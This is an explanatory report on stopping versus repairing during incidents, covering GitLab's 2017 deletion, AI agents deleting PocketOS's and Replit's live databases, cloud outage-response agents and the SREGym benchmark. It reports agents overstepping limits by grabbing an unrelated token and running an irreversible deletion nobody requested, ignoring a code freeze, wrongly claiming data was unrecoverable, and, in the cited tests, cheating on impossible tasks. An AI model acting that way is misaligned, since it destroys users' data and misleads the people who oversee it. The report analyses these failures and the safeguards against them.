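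GitLab (2017) reported that the site was back at 18:14 on February 1, after an outage of about 18 hours. By its account, GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was safe, and GitLab later used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

### What a silent repair would have risked

If the engineer had told nobody and tried to restore the database himself, the alarm would have exposed the problem within minutes, so speaking up first gained little time. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about whether people will admit mistakes they could hide.

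If the engineer had tried to repair the database without telling anyone, he could have made the loss much worse. He did not know that the regular backups were missing, so he would have spent time looking for them, alone and tired, after midnight. He knew about the staging copy because he had made it, and he might have managed to restore it. But one more mistake, such as copying the data in the wrong direction, could have destroyed the best remaining copy. GitLab would then have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of six, assuming the older snapshot survived.

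The staging copy may also have been at risk from GitLab's next automatic refresh of staging, due at 01:00, about an hour and a half after the deletion. If the refresh had run as usual, it might have replaced the good copy with the remains of the live database. It's not clear that it would have worked with the live server in that state, and the team had already backed up the staging data by then.

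Waiting ten minutes for a reply to a request for help, before touching anything else, would have made the 18-hour outage only about 1% longer. The delay would have mattered more if a working backup could have restored the site in ten minutes. But the engineer could not know how long a restoration would take until someone had checked the backups, and he could tell his colleagues before starting to check.

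### Telling the public

GitLab was vague at first in its Twitter messages, which The Next Web (2017) reproduced. It announced "emergency database maintenance", then mentioned "issues" with the live database. It then admitted that it had accidentally deleted data and linked to its engineers' working notes, which had been private until then.

The notes were unusually frank. In the copy saved at 02:14, less than three hours after the deletion, GitLab had already written that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. GitLab also streamed the recovery live on YouTube, where the audience peaked at about 5,000.

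Sijbrandij doubted that the openness had made the recovery faster, although he said a PostgreSQL expert who joined the calls had really helped. He thought the main benefit was that other developers could understand what had happened and sympathise. The openness also led some people to believe wrongly that the incident affected everyone who used GitLab's software, including customers who ran it on their own servers. GitLab decided to involve its marketing team in future major outages to explain who was affected.

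GitLab also added public notes and live streams to its instructions for major outages. Its current guide, *Incident Management*, tells staff to declare an incident even if they are unsure, and to inform the public within an hour about any incident that lasts more than five minutes. Google's notices of its Gemini, Oregon and London outages would all have missed that deadline.

The engineer had put his own name in the notes. According to Increment, Sijbrandij advised him to remove it, and the engineer argued that leaving it in was more transparent but eventually agreed. GitLab's first article about the incident called him "team-member-1". In the postmortem, the company said it would redact names in future because other engineers might be uncomfortable with the publicity. Sijbrandij's advice also protected the engineer from a decision he had made on one of the worst nights of his career. The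 engineer, Peterse, has since described the incident under his own name in *What it was like working for GitLab*, calling it the "lowest and scariest moment" of his time there.

His honesty does not seem to have hurt him at GitLab. He had qualified for a promotion just before the incident, and GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced in March that he had received it. A spokesman quoted in Business Insider's *A startup with $25 million in funding is in crisis mode* had already said that more than one employee was at fault, because the backup systems were not working either. GitLab's employees had a public example of someone who admitted a serious mistake and was not punished, unlike some of the workers in the experiments by Sloof and his colleagues. But the company was under public scrutiny at the time, and it may have treated people differently when their mistakes attracted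 less attention.

### Making mistakes easier to undo

GitLab considered preventing engineers from running certain commands on its servers, but decided to focus on making recovery easier. It argued in its postmortem that a safer delete command would only protect against data loss from that command, while a good backup would also help with the many other ways data can disappear, including disk failure.

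Besides planning for recovery, GitLab planned to change the text on engineers' screens so they could easily tell which server they were using. Riggs suggested a stronger safeguard, a script that would check it was running on a standby before setting up the copy. His company offered tools for managing standbys and backups, so he had an interest in recommending them. But such a check would probably have prevented this deletion, and GitLab could have used it alongside better backups.

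The company began taking snapshots of the live database every hour instead of once a day. It later added a copy that it deliberately kept eight hours behind. An ordinary standby does not protect against an accidental deletion, because it repeats the deletion almost immediately.

GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes how the delayed copy helped in October 2018, after a user deleted a label that GitLab's developers used to organise their work. The engineers paused the delayed copy so that the deletion could not reach it. They then brought it forward to just before the deletion and copied the missing information back, all within 90 minutes. Fetching a full backup alone would have taken about five hours.

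In November 2022, another engineer accidentally deleted a component that GitLab's live databases depended on. According to GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30*, the deletion happened during a routine task on a development machine, and it took the whole site down. About 13 million requests failed. But the engineers identified the missing component within minutes and could simply reinstall it.

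According to its disaster recovery policy, GitLab now tests its backups every day by restoring its main databases from them, and practises its recovery procedures every quarter. A daily restore test in 2017 would have revealed the missing backups within a day of the first failure.

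## An AI coding agent's deletion of the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Like GitLab's engineer, the agent was trying to fix a problem that was not urgent.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The main account of what it did is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

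### From the mismatch to the deletion

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning some login details weren't what the system expected. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that Railway provides. To do that, it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses, also allowed every other command in the account, including deletion.

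The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Customers who delete a volume on Railway's website can undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent used an older interface, meant for programs, that deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to disappear with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He seems to mean the command alone, since he also calls it a "9-second API call" and gives no times for the mismatch or the search for a token. So someone watching the agent might have had more than nine seconds to step in, but only before it sent the command.

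The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent used an account-wide token to delete a live volume, with immediate effect | Crane and Railway agree, and both published the command |
| The agent met a credential mismatch in staging and found the token in an unrelated file | Crane's account; Railway adds only that the token was on the user's machine |
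| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane's account |
| The agent believed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's own explanation, which it wrote when Crane asked for one |

Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power, but Abdelwahab replied that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway did not make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab is better placed to know how the tokens work, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. He described no way to limit an ordinary token to one kind of command, so a token for managing the live service's web addresses might still have been able to delete that service's storage.

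### Where the agent should have stopped

Under a stop-the-line rule, the agent should have stopped and alerted someone when it hit the credential mismatch, which was an abnormality like the seatbelt bolt that will not tighten. Stopping there would have done very little harm, because no customer was using staging and the routine task could have waited until someone looked at the login details.

A rule telling the agent to stop after making a mistake would have been useless here. The agent had not yet made a mistake when it encountered the mismatch, and once it had sent the delete command, there was nothing left to stop.

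When the agent found the mismatch, it could have told Crane and kept reading files to learn more, just as a Toyota worker who pulls the cord keeps working until the end of the cycle. The latest safe point to stop was just before it used the token, because nobody had given it that access for this task. Coding work is full of small obstacles, such as failed tests and missing files. An agent that waited for a person at each one would be of little use, but few of them require someone else's credentials.

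Anthropic had already seen Opus 4.6 push past obstacles in this way. The model's system card, a document describing its tests, reports that Anthropic gave it impossible tasks on a computer with ordinary windows and menus. Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to invent workarounds without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* also quotes Anthropic on the model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which the company observed when its staff tried out the model. According to The American Bazaar, the model once used someone else's token for the code-hosting site GitHub.

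The results of the coding tests were better. Anthropic tested the model in more than a hundred realistic programming scenarios, some of which tempted it to delete data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. One deletion does not contradict that result, because a more cautious model can still occasionally make a serious mistake. But the impossible tasks, in which the model could succeed only by doing something nobody had approved, may be the scenarios most like the PocketOS incident.

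Instructions to speak up help only partly. In a separate test with impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions. When instructed not to cheat and to tell the user if a task was infeasible, it still cheated 23% of the time. Since the deletion, Crane has similarly argued that written rules are only advisory for a model, and that the systems it can reach have to enforce the limits.

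A person might also have stopped the command. One commenter in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a discussion that Crane started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that Cursor asks for approval before running external commands unless the user has set it to always allow them. Crane did not say in the post which setting PocketOS used. If approvals were off, Railway's systems were the last thing that could have blocked the deletion.

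Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Another commenter pointed out that if the system only asks for the word DELETE, the agent can send it. Railway instead now delays deletions by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on the website. Like GitLab's delayed copy of its database, this gives people time to notice a mistake.

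### How long the data was missing

News reports disagree about the date, the length of the disruption and the fate of the data. The date is the easiest to settle, because Crane's post of Saturday, April 25, places the deletion on the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also give April 24. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report by Leib (2026), implies April 25 by calling Sunday the day after the incident, but that was the date of the post.

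The 30-hour figure also comes from Crane, who wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* reports this as an outage of more than 30 hours. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* page repeats the claim of a 30-hour outage and adds "significant data loss".

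By the time Crane posted, PocketOS was already running again on a three-month-old backup, so the service was probably down for less than 30 hours. The data added since that backup was missing for longer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, and Abdelwahab says the company got all of it back.

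Leib quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper also says it took 30 minutes from when his team connected with Crane. But Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and says Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible". The public accounts do not explain why two days then passed before the data was restored. Perhaps Cooper read Crane's message as a complaint, and it did not reach anyone who could look for a copy of the data. If so, Crane signalled promptly but the problem took two days to escalate.

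Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used, and Cooper's statement mentions both kinds. Either way, Crane was wrong when he wrote on Saturday that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, though he had good reason to believe it because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

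Cursor and Anthropic seem to have made no public statement, at least at first. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either after the recovery (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation. It concluded that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane published the reply as a confession.

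A language model writes such a reply from the text of the session, which consists of its instructions, the commands it ran, the results, any reasoning it wrote down, and the user's question. It can therefore repeat facts that are in the text. It is less clear whether it can also report what led it to act, and the commenters on Hacker News argued about this at length. One said the model can only construct a reason afterwards. Others answered that it can still consult its written reasoning, and others again that this reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. Several added that people also invent reasons for their own behaviour.

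These opinions suggest how to read the agent's reply. A log of the session would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. It would support the agent's claim about guessing only if the agent had written down that assumption before sending the command. Crane published the command and the explanation but not the full log. The claim is plausible, since a guess would explain why an agent working in staging deleted a live volume, but it is still only the agent's account, written in reply to an upset customer.

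At least one part of the confession is exaggerated. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands without an explicit request, but git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued, fairly, that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, but that doesn't mean it broke the rule. Notebookcheck's version of the quotation leaves out the word "git", which makes the violation look clear-cut. If the agent ignored a rule that plainly covered the deletion, writing more rules will not do much to prevent a repeat, but if the rules had a gap, it is worth closing.

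Agents have apologised in similar terms after other deletions. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes another agent that blamed its "own carelessness". Carelessness could explain almost any accidental deletion, so admitting to it does little to help the user find the cause.

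### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

An agent can also be wrong about the state of the data, which is more dangerous because the user has to act on the agent's report straight away. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

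Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when prompted to score itself on a scale of data catastrophe, it gave 95 out of 100. The agent also told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back a database and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin could check this by trying a rollback, but nobody can check whether the agent panicked.

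Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. LatestLY reproduces his posts from July 18, and Vanlightly's *Remediation* also describes him recovering the data against the agent's advice. Other reports are consistent with this: The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers "any database changes", and NDTV reports that Masad said two days later that users could restore a backup with one click. The evidence that this particular rollback succeeded comes from Lemkin himself, but he was publicly criticising Replit at the time and had no obvious reason to invent good news.

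The agent may have stated a guess about the rollback as a fact. Some reports said it had lied, but lying would require knowing that a rollback was possible, and nothing in the published exchanges shows that the agent had checked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would no longer rely on the agent's account of the deletion.

A false report that data is gone can do as much harm as no report. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer who hears nothing and discovers a deletion after a day still has a day to reverse it. If the customer is wrongly told at once that the deletion is permanent, and believes it, they may let the 48 hours run out. They may also start rebuilding, which can overwrite a usable copy or leave them with two sets of records to merge.

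PocketOS suffered some of this harm, although Railway's website and documentation had misled Crane, not the agent. Crane restored the old backup and began reconstructing three months of bookings by hand. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, a payment service, but had no accounts in the restored database. Before Railway found the data, he expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

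The opposite error, wrongly reporting that a good backup exists, is also dangerous because the user may then delete the only remaining copy or put off looking for one. It is unclear from Anthropic's tests how far to trust Opus 4.6's reports on its own work. It misrepresented what it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 did in one comparison and less often in another.

Silence is worse than an inaccurate warning when the damage is still spreading, as it was at Knight Capital, because even an inaccurate warning gets people looking. But an agent can avoid both silence and guessing. Lemkin's agent would have served him better by telling him that it had deleted the database and had not checked whether a rollback was possible.

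### The agent and a human responder

The GitLab engineer also destroyed a live database during a repair, so his response is a useful comparison.

| | PocketOS's agent | GitLab's engineer |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | A credential mismatch | A standby server that had fallen behind |
| What they halted | Nothing, as far as Crane reports | The delete command, after a second or two |
| Whom they told, and when | Crane, when he asked | His colleagues, right after stopping the command |

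The last row may be unfair to the agent. Crane does not describe how he discovered the deletion, so the agent may have reported it before he asked for an explanation. He also does not mention any attempt by the agent to restore the data. Crane himself contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the agent cannot have delayed the alarm by much.

Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. He offers no data, and his company had an interest in directing attention to the agent. People also keep going, especially before they realise anything serious has happened. GitLab's engineer did ask for help after the deletion, but had first kept working through an evening of failed repairs, and Knight's engineers changed seven more servers during a crisis.

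GitLab's engineer did his damage even faster than the agent, so speed does not separate the two cases either. A clearer difference is that he was authorized to use both servers and mistook one for the other, whereas the agent went looking for access it had not been given. PocketOS could have caught that before any data was at risk. If the agent had asked Crane whether it could use a token from another file to delete a volume, he would almost certainly have refused, even without knowing how much the token could do.

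## AI agents as outage responders

PocketOS's agent was doing a coding task when it deleted the database. Cloud companies now also sell agents that respond to outages. These agents usually deal with faults they did not cause, and their owners have decided in advance what they may change.

Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the AWS Ops Agent, which it called the DevOps Agent until late 2026. Both can start work when an alert arrives. They search logs, measurements and recent releases for a likely cause and propose a mitigation.

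### What the agents may do alone

Neither product needs approval to investigate. AWS's agent starts investigating automatically when a connected ticketing or monitoring tool reports an incident, according to *Working with DevOps Agent*. It has been able to change customers' systems only since August 25, 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*. This ability is off by default, and an operator has to approve each change. The agent's proposal gives the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it.

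Microsoft lets customers choose whether its Azure agent needs approval to change infrastructure. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents, yet new incident response plans default to Autonomous. In October 2025, Microsoft had described an agent that by default never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. The current default is less risky while the agent has only its initial read permission, because it has to ask for temporary access to do more. It becomes dangerous when a team grants the agent lasting permission to make changes and forgets that new plans are set to Autonomous.

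| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Investigates and sends messages; in Autonomous mode, also changes systems | Investigates and posts its findings |
| With a person's approval | Changes systems in Review mode | Changes systems |
| Never | Runs delete commands, or any command on Azure's store of passwords and keys | Deletes resources or alters the limits on permissions |
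| Recorded for each change | The operation, time, trigger and result | The operation and the person who approved it |

Both companies block the kind of command that destroyed PocketOS's database, and at AWS even an operator's approval does not lift the block. The drawback is that if someone causes an outage by adding a faulty component, undoing the change may require deleting it, which a person then has to do.

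AWS also restricts the agent to a list of supported operations. Takayama (2026) tested this soon after the release in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. He first deleted a network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included adding a rule to allow the traffic again, but AWS blocked the command because it was not on the list. In a second test, the network lacked a route. Takayama approved the agent's command to create one, and the application recovered.

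The blocked repair would only have reversed the latest change, which is what Google's engineers usually try first. AWS may have extended the list since August. Before an outage, a team still needs to find out which of its usual repairs the agent cannot run.

### A memory alert at 3:47 a.m.

Microsoft illustrates its product with an invented incident. At 3:47 a.m., the alerting service PagerDuty reports high memory use on a live server program. The agent, in Review mode, acknowledges the alert and investigates. Memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30. Nobody has released new software recently, and the agent's notes show that a restart solved a similar problem on January 15.

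The agent posts this evidence, a proposal to restart the program, and two buttons, Approve and Deny. After a person approves, the agent restarts the program, checks that memory use has fallen to 42%, and marks the incident resolved.

The restart follows the mitigate-first rule, because it needs no diagnosis. But nobody has found out why memory was climbing. If memory started from about 42% at 1:30 and climbs again at the same rate, it will be back at 94% shortly after 6 a.m. Marking the incident resolved makes it easy to skip the search for the root cause. The notes will then contain a second case in which a restart appeared to work.

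In Review mode, somebody has to wake up and approve the agent's proposal, even though Microsoft presents the example as something the agent handles while its owner sleeps. An acknowledgement normally stops PagerDuty from paging anyone else, so a team that lets an agent acknowledge alerts must make sure the proposal reaches someone.

### Tests on simulated outages

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested agents on 90 simulated outages. For each one, the researchers introduce a fault into a live copy of a realistic online service, such as a hotel booking site with simulated customers. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. It first submits a diagnosis, which an AI model grades against the true cause. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then tries to mitigate the outage, and a program checks whether the fault is gone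 and the service is healthy.

The researchers tested Stratus, an agent built for outages, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each had three attempts at every problem.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Mitigation after a correct diagnosis | Mitigation after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
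| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

AI companies have released stronger models since, so today's agents would probably score higher, but the relation between the columns is more likely to hold for them. Between a sixth and a third of the successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis. In some of these cases the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to help, and in others it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. A correct diagnosis still helped every agent a great deal.

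SREGym requires more than the mitigate-first rules do. An action that spared users but left the fault in place would count as a failure, although Google's engineers would welcome it during an outage. SREGym also requires a diagnosis first, so it does not show how quickly an agent could restore service if told to mitigate at once. On average, the agents took between 6 and 22 minutes to mitigate a failure, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes.

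The figures in the table come from runs without distractions. In other runs, the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances like those live systems constantly produce. The rate of correct diagnoses fell by about ten percentage points for three of the four pairings and by two for the weakest. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was investigating. Mitigation was less affected, except for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%.

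Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that older tests lack. In one, a disk occasionally fails to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. In another, a short slowdown makes requests time out, and each one is retried up to 30 times, which keeps the service overloaded after the slowdown ends. No agent identified both the retry settings and the shortage of computing power they interacted with. Yet across the thirteen problems, Claude Code mitigated the failure in 74% of its runs while diagnosing it correctly in only 38%. This is a good argument for not requiring it to explain a failure before acting.

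Two earlier tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, supplied 34 of the 90 problems. AIOpsLab splits the response to an outage into detecting, locating, explaining and mitigating it, and scores each part separately. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that simply keeps restarting components can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because the restarts clear the alert without removing the defect. An agent could therefore score well on such a test by silencing alarms.

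SREGym's success rates depend on the state of the system at the end, so they are a poor measure of harm done along the way. The number of attempts is a rough measure of needless actions. Without distractions, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The researchers attribute Stratus's high mitigation rate to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. Knight Capital could not undo its trades, so two extra attempts there might have cost millions of dollars.

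### Running a tested rollback or improvising a repair

Google's mitigate-first approach depends on practised mitigations, notes taken during the incident and regular updates. Agents already handle the notes and updates fairly well.

The AWS agent keeps a timeline and a running summary of the impact, suspected cause and next steps. AWS stores the agent's activity in a journal that nobody can alter. A similar record, if made public, could have shown whether PocketOS's agent wrote down its guess before acting.

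An agent can alert people with almost no effort by posting to a chat channel while it investigates. Microsoft's Review mode does not delay messages, so the agent can send alerts even when it is not allowed to change the system. In Autonomous mode, though, the standard report comes after the change, when it is too late for a colleague to object. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, describes agents also taking on the coordinating role. AWS now lets one team's agent lead an investigation across several teams, though people still approve the changes.

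Prepared mitigations are harder to buy. AWS gives examples in which its agent recommends a generic mitigation, either rolling back a release or adding capacity, but the customer's engineers still have to build and practise the rollback. AWS also describes connecting the agent to a feature-flag tool so that it can suggest which feature to switch off. That works only if developers have already put the feature behind a flag.

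Letting an agent run a tested rollback is much safer than letting it improvise a repair. For a rollback, the agent needs to know only roughly where the fault lies. Engineers can check in advance that the old version still works with current data and requests, which Knight's engineers had not done. An improvised repair is untested and depends far more on the diagnosis. SREGym's agents got the diagnosis wrong in 27% to 60% of runs even without distractions.

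Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the agent improvises a fix than when it proposes a rehearsed one. An engineer woken at night can decide quickly whether to run a rollback that worked in last month's drill, but would have to check the agent's reasoning or take it on trust to judge a newly written configuration change. AWS describes going further, with a mitigation plan passed to a coding agent that edits the software and pushes the changes to the code repository. The team's usual tests could still catch a bad edit before release, but running them takes time that a prepared rollback would save.

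The products can partly enforce this distinction. Microsoft's customers can give the agent a custom role that allows only certain operations on one resource, or a broad role that lets it manage everything in a group. A team could therefore let the agent restart one program at any hour and require approval for everything else. The role would permit a restart whether or not it was a good idea, so the team should probably also limit how many restarts the agent may do in a row.

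Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of proposals they always approve. Few teams will see many similar production incidents in a month. Even twenty good proposals in a row would be limited evidence, because an agent that is wrong one time in seven would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Rehearsals on a test system would provide more evidence, because engineers can repeat them as often as they like and include cases in which the usual action is wrong.

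### Faster recovery and lost practice

AWS describes an outage at Western Governors University that took 28 minutes to resolve with the agent, compared with an estimated two hours without it. The agent traced the fault to the settings of one function, using internal documentation that staff had not found. AWS also says that customers in its preview programme reported that recovery times fell by up to 75% and that the agent identified the right root cause 94% of the time.

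These figures come from the seller. The two hours are an estimate of something that did not happen, and "up to 75%" describes the best case. The 94% is far above any result in SREGym, perhaps because everyday outages are easier than the researchers' problems, or because satisfied customers are more likely to report. The university's gain came from a faster diagnosis. According to *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026), Microsoft's own team uses its agent in a similar way, to investigate faults and sort errors. If agents can make diagnosis quick and reliable, there will be less reason to mitigate an outage before knowing its cause.

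Some engineers who use these agents doubt that this condition holds. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses the company's Claude models in real incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), he considers AI superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation when looking for a root cause. His criticism is consistent with the SREGym agents' tendency to pursue the first anomaly they find, and it carries some weight because his employer sells the models.

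Other engineers worry that human responders will lose their skills. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling the routine incidents that agents take over, so they have had less practice when agents hand them the hardest cases. Kalache designed a self-healing system at LinkedIn in 2012, so he does not oppose automation. Elizabeth (2026), in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, traces the worry to a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation.

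Suppose five engineers share 100 incidents a year, and an agent takes over 95 of them. Each engineer goes from 20 incidents a year to one, and that one is a case the agent could not solve. The engineers still have to approve the agent's riskier proposals, and with less practice they may get worse at spotting bad ones. A team could keep some routine daytime incidents for people, with the agent watching, and accept slower recovery in those cases.

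## When stopping is better and when restoring first is better

Whether to halt depends mostly on how much harm each minute of stopping or continuing would do. Five other conditions also matter, and the table compares the cases on all seven. Several cases involved more than one decision, so each column describes a single situation. The GitLab column covers the repair of the standby before the deletion, and the PocketOS column covers the moment when the agent found the credential mismatch.

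| Condition | Toyota: a faulty part | Virginia Mason: a doubtful treatment | Google: an outage | Knight: faulty trading | GitLab: the standby repair | PocketOS: the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from standing still | Lost production | Depends on the patient | High | Small next to the losses | Low | Almost none |
| Harm from running on | Rework | Injury or death | Equally high | About $10 million a minute | Low | None |
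| Fault spreads or repeats | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Help arrives | Within seconds | After a phone call | Within minutes | Staff already there | Key colleague away | Unclear |
| Tested mitigation exists | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Wrong repair can be undone | Usually | Often not | Usually | No | No | Not by PocketOS |
| Halt leaves work half done | Only in mid-cycle | In surgery | Rarely | Some orders unfilled | Standby left empty | No |

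An agent that responds to outages faces the conditions of whatever service it looks after, so Google's column is the nearest guide.

Stopping does almost no harm when nothing depends on the work, as in PocketOS's staging environment. During an outage, users have already lost the service, so waiting for help before acting only prolongs the harm.

Continuing to run does the most harm when damage builds up by the minute, as it did at Knight. Sometimes the larger loss from not stopping comes later. In Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012), Mark Graban recalls a tour guide at a Toyota plant saying that leaders may have to choose between losing $1 million by stopping the line and losing $10 million by not stopping it.

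A halt prevents more damage when the fault repeats, like the broken thread in Toyoda's loom, than when a defect is isolated.

A halt does less harm the sooner help arrives. Toyota's team leader comes within seconds, but the GitLab engineer who understood the copying tool was away that night. The first person to arrive may also need help. The Lean Enterprise Institute advises factories to have team leaders for immediate questions and enough maintenance engineers for deeper problems. It mentions a plant that had concentrated all its maintenance staff on a few machines, an arrangement that is hard to keep up once every worker can call for help.

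The case for restoring first is stronger when the mitigation has been practised, because it is more likely to work and less likely to do damage. An untested mitigation can be worse than waiting. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute global outage of YouTube in 2016. Google's engineers tried load shedding, turning some requests away so that the servers could cope with the rest. This risky procedure did not end the outage, and it caused a chain of further failures.

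Responders can risk a doubtful repair if they can undo it. A backup helps only if the repair cannot damage it too, and Crane complained that PocketOS's backups were in the same "blast radius" as its database. The backup must also be quick to restore, and GitLab once needed more than a week to restore a snapshot of one of its disks. When Toyota's leaders decide whether to let a defect pass, they similarly consider whether it can be fixed later. Graban notes that workers may be able to fix a steering wheel at the end of the line, but not a wiring harness deep inside the car.

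Stopping work partway through can cause new faults, so Toyota's line finishes the current cycle before it stops. For the same reason, a surgeon cannot simply stop halfway through an operation.

These conditions often conflict. A fault may be getting worse while the only person who understands it is an hour away, or a rollback may be ready but would change a database that nobody can replace. Estimating how much harm each condition could add or prevent makes it possible to weigh them together.

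### A simple cost comparison

Shin and Min compared the expected costs of two policies for a whole production line. A similar comparison works for a single incident, using six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Cost per minute of a halt |
| D | Damage per minute of running on |
| T | Minutes until help arrives |
| R | Minutes the repair takes |
| p | Chance that self-repair works |
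| L | Extra loss if self-repair fails |

A repair here can be any action that ends the harm, including a rollback. A tested mitigation raises p, and a good backup lowers L.

Someone who halts keeps the work standing still for T minutes while help is on its way, and for another R minutes during the repair. Halting therefore costs:

H(T + R)

Someone who repairs first lets the work run on for R minutes, which costs DR. If the repair works, there is nothing more to pay. If it fails, they suffer the extra loss L and then have to halt after all, at a cost of H(T + R). The chance of failure is 1 − p, so the expected cost, meaning the average over many such incidents, is:

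DR + (1 − p)(L + H(T + R))

Repairing first is better when this is less than H(T + R). Subtracting (1 − p)H(T + R) from both sides leaves a simpler test. Repairing first is cheaper when:

DR + (1 − p)L < pH(T + R)

The left side is the expected loss from attempting a repair, which is the damage during the attempt plus the extra loss from a failed repair multiplied by the chance of failure. The right side is the expected loss the attempt prevents, which is the loss from the halt multiplied by the chance of avoiding it.

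The same test can show how reliable a repair has to be. Solving it for p gives:

p > (DR + L) / (H(T + R) + L)

If the damage during the repair exceeds the harm from the entire halt, the repair would need a more than 100% chance of working to justify trying it first. Even a repair that is certain to work should then wait until someone has stopped the system.

### Three illustrations

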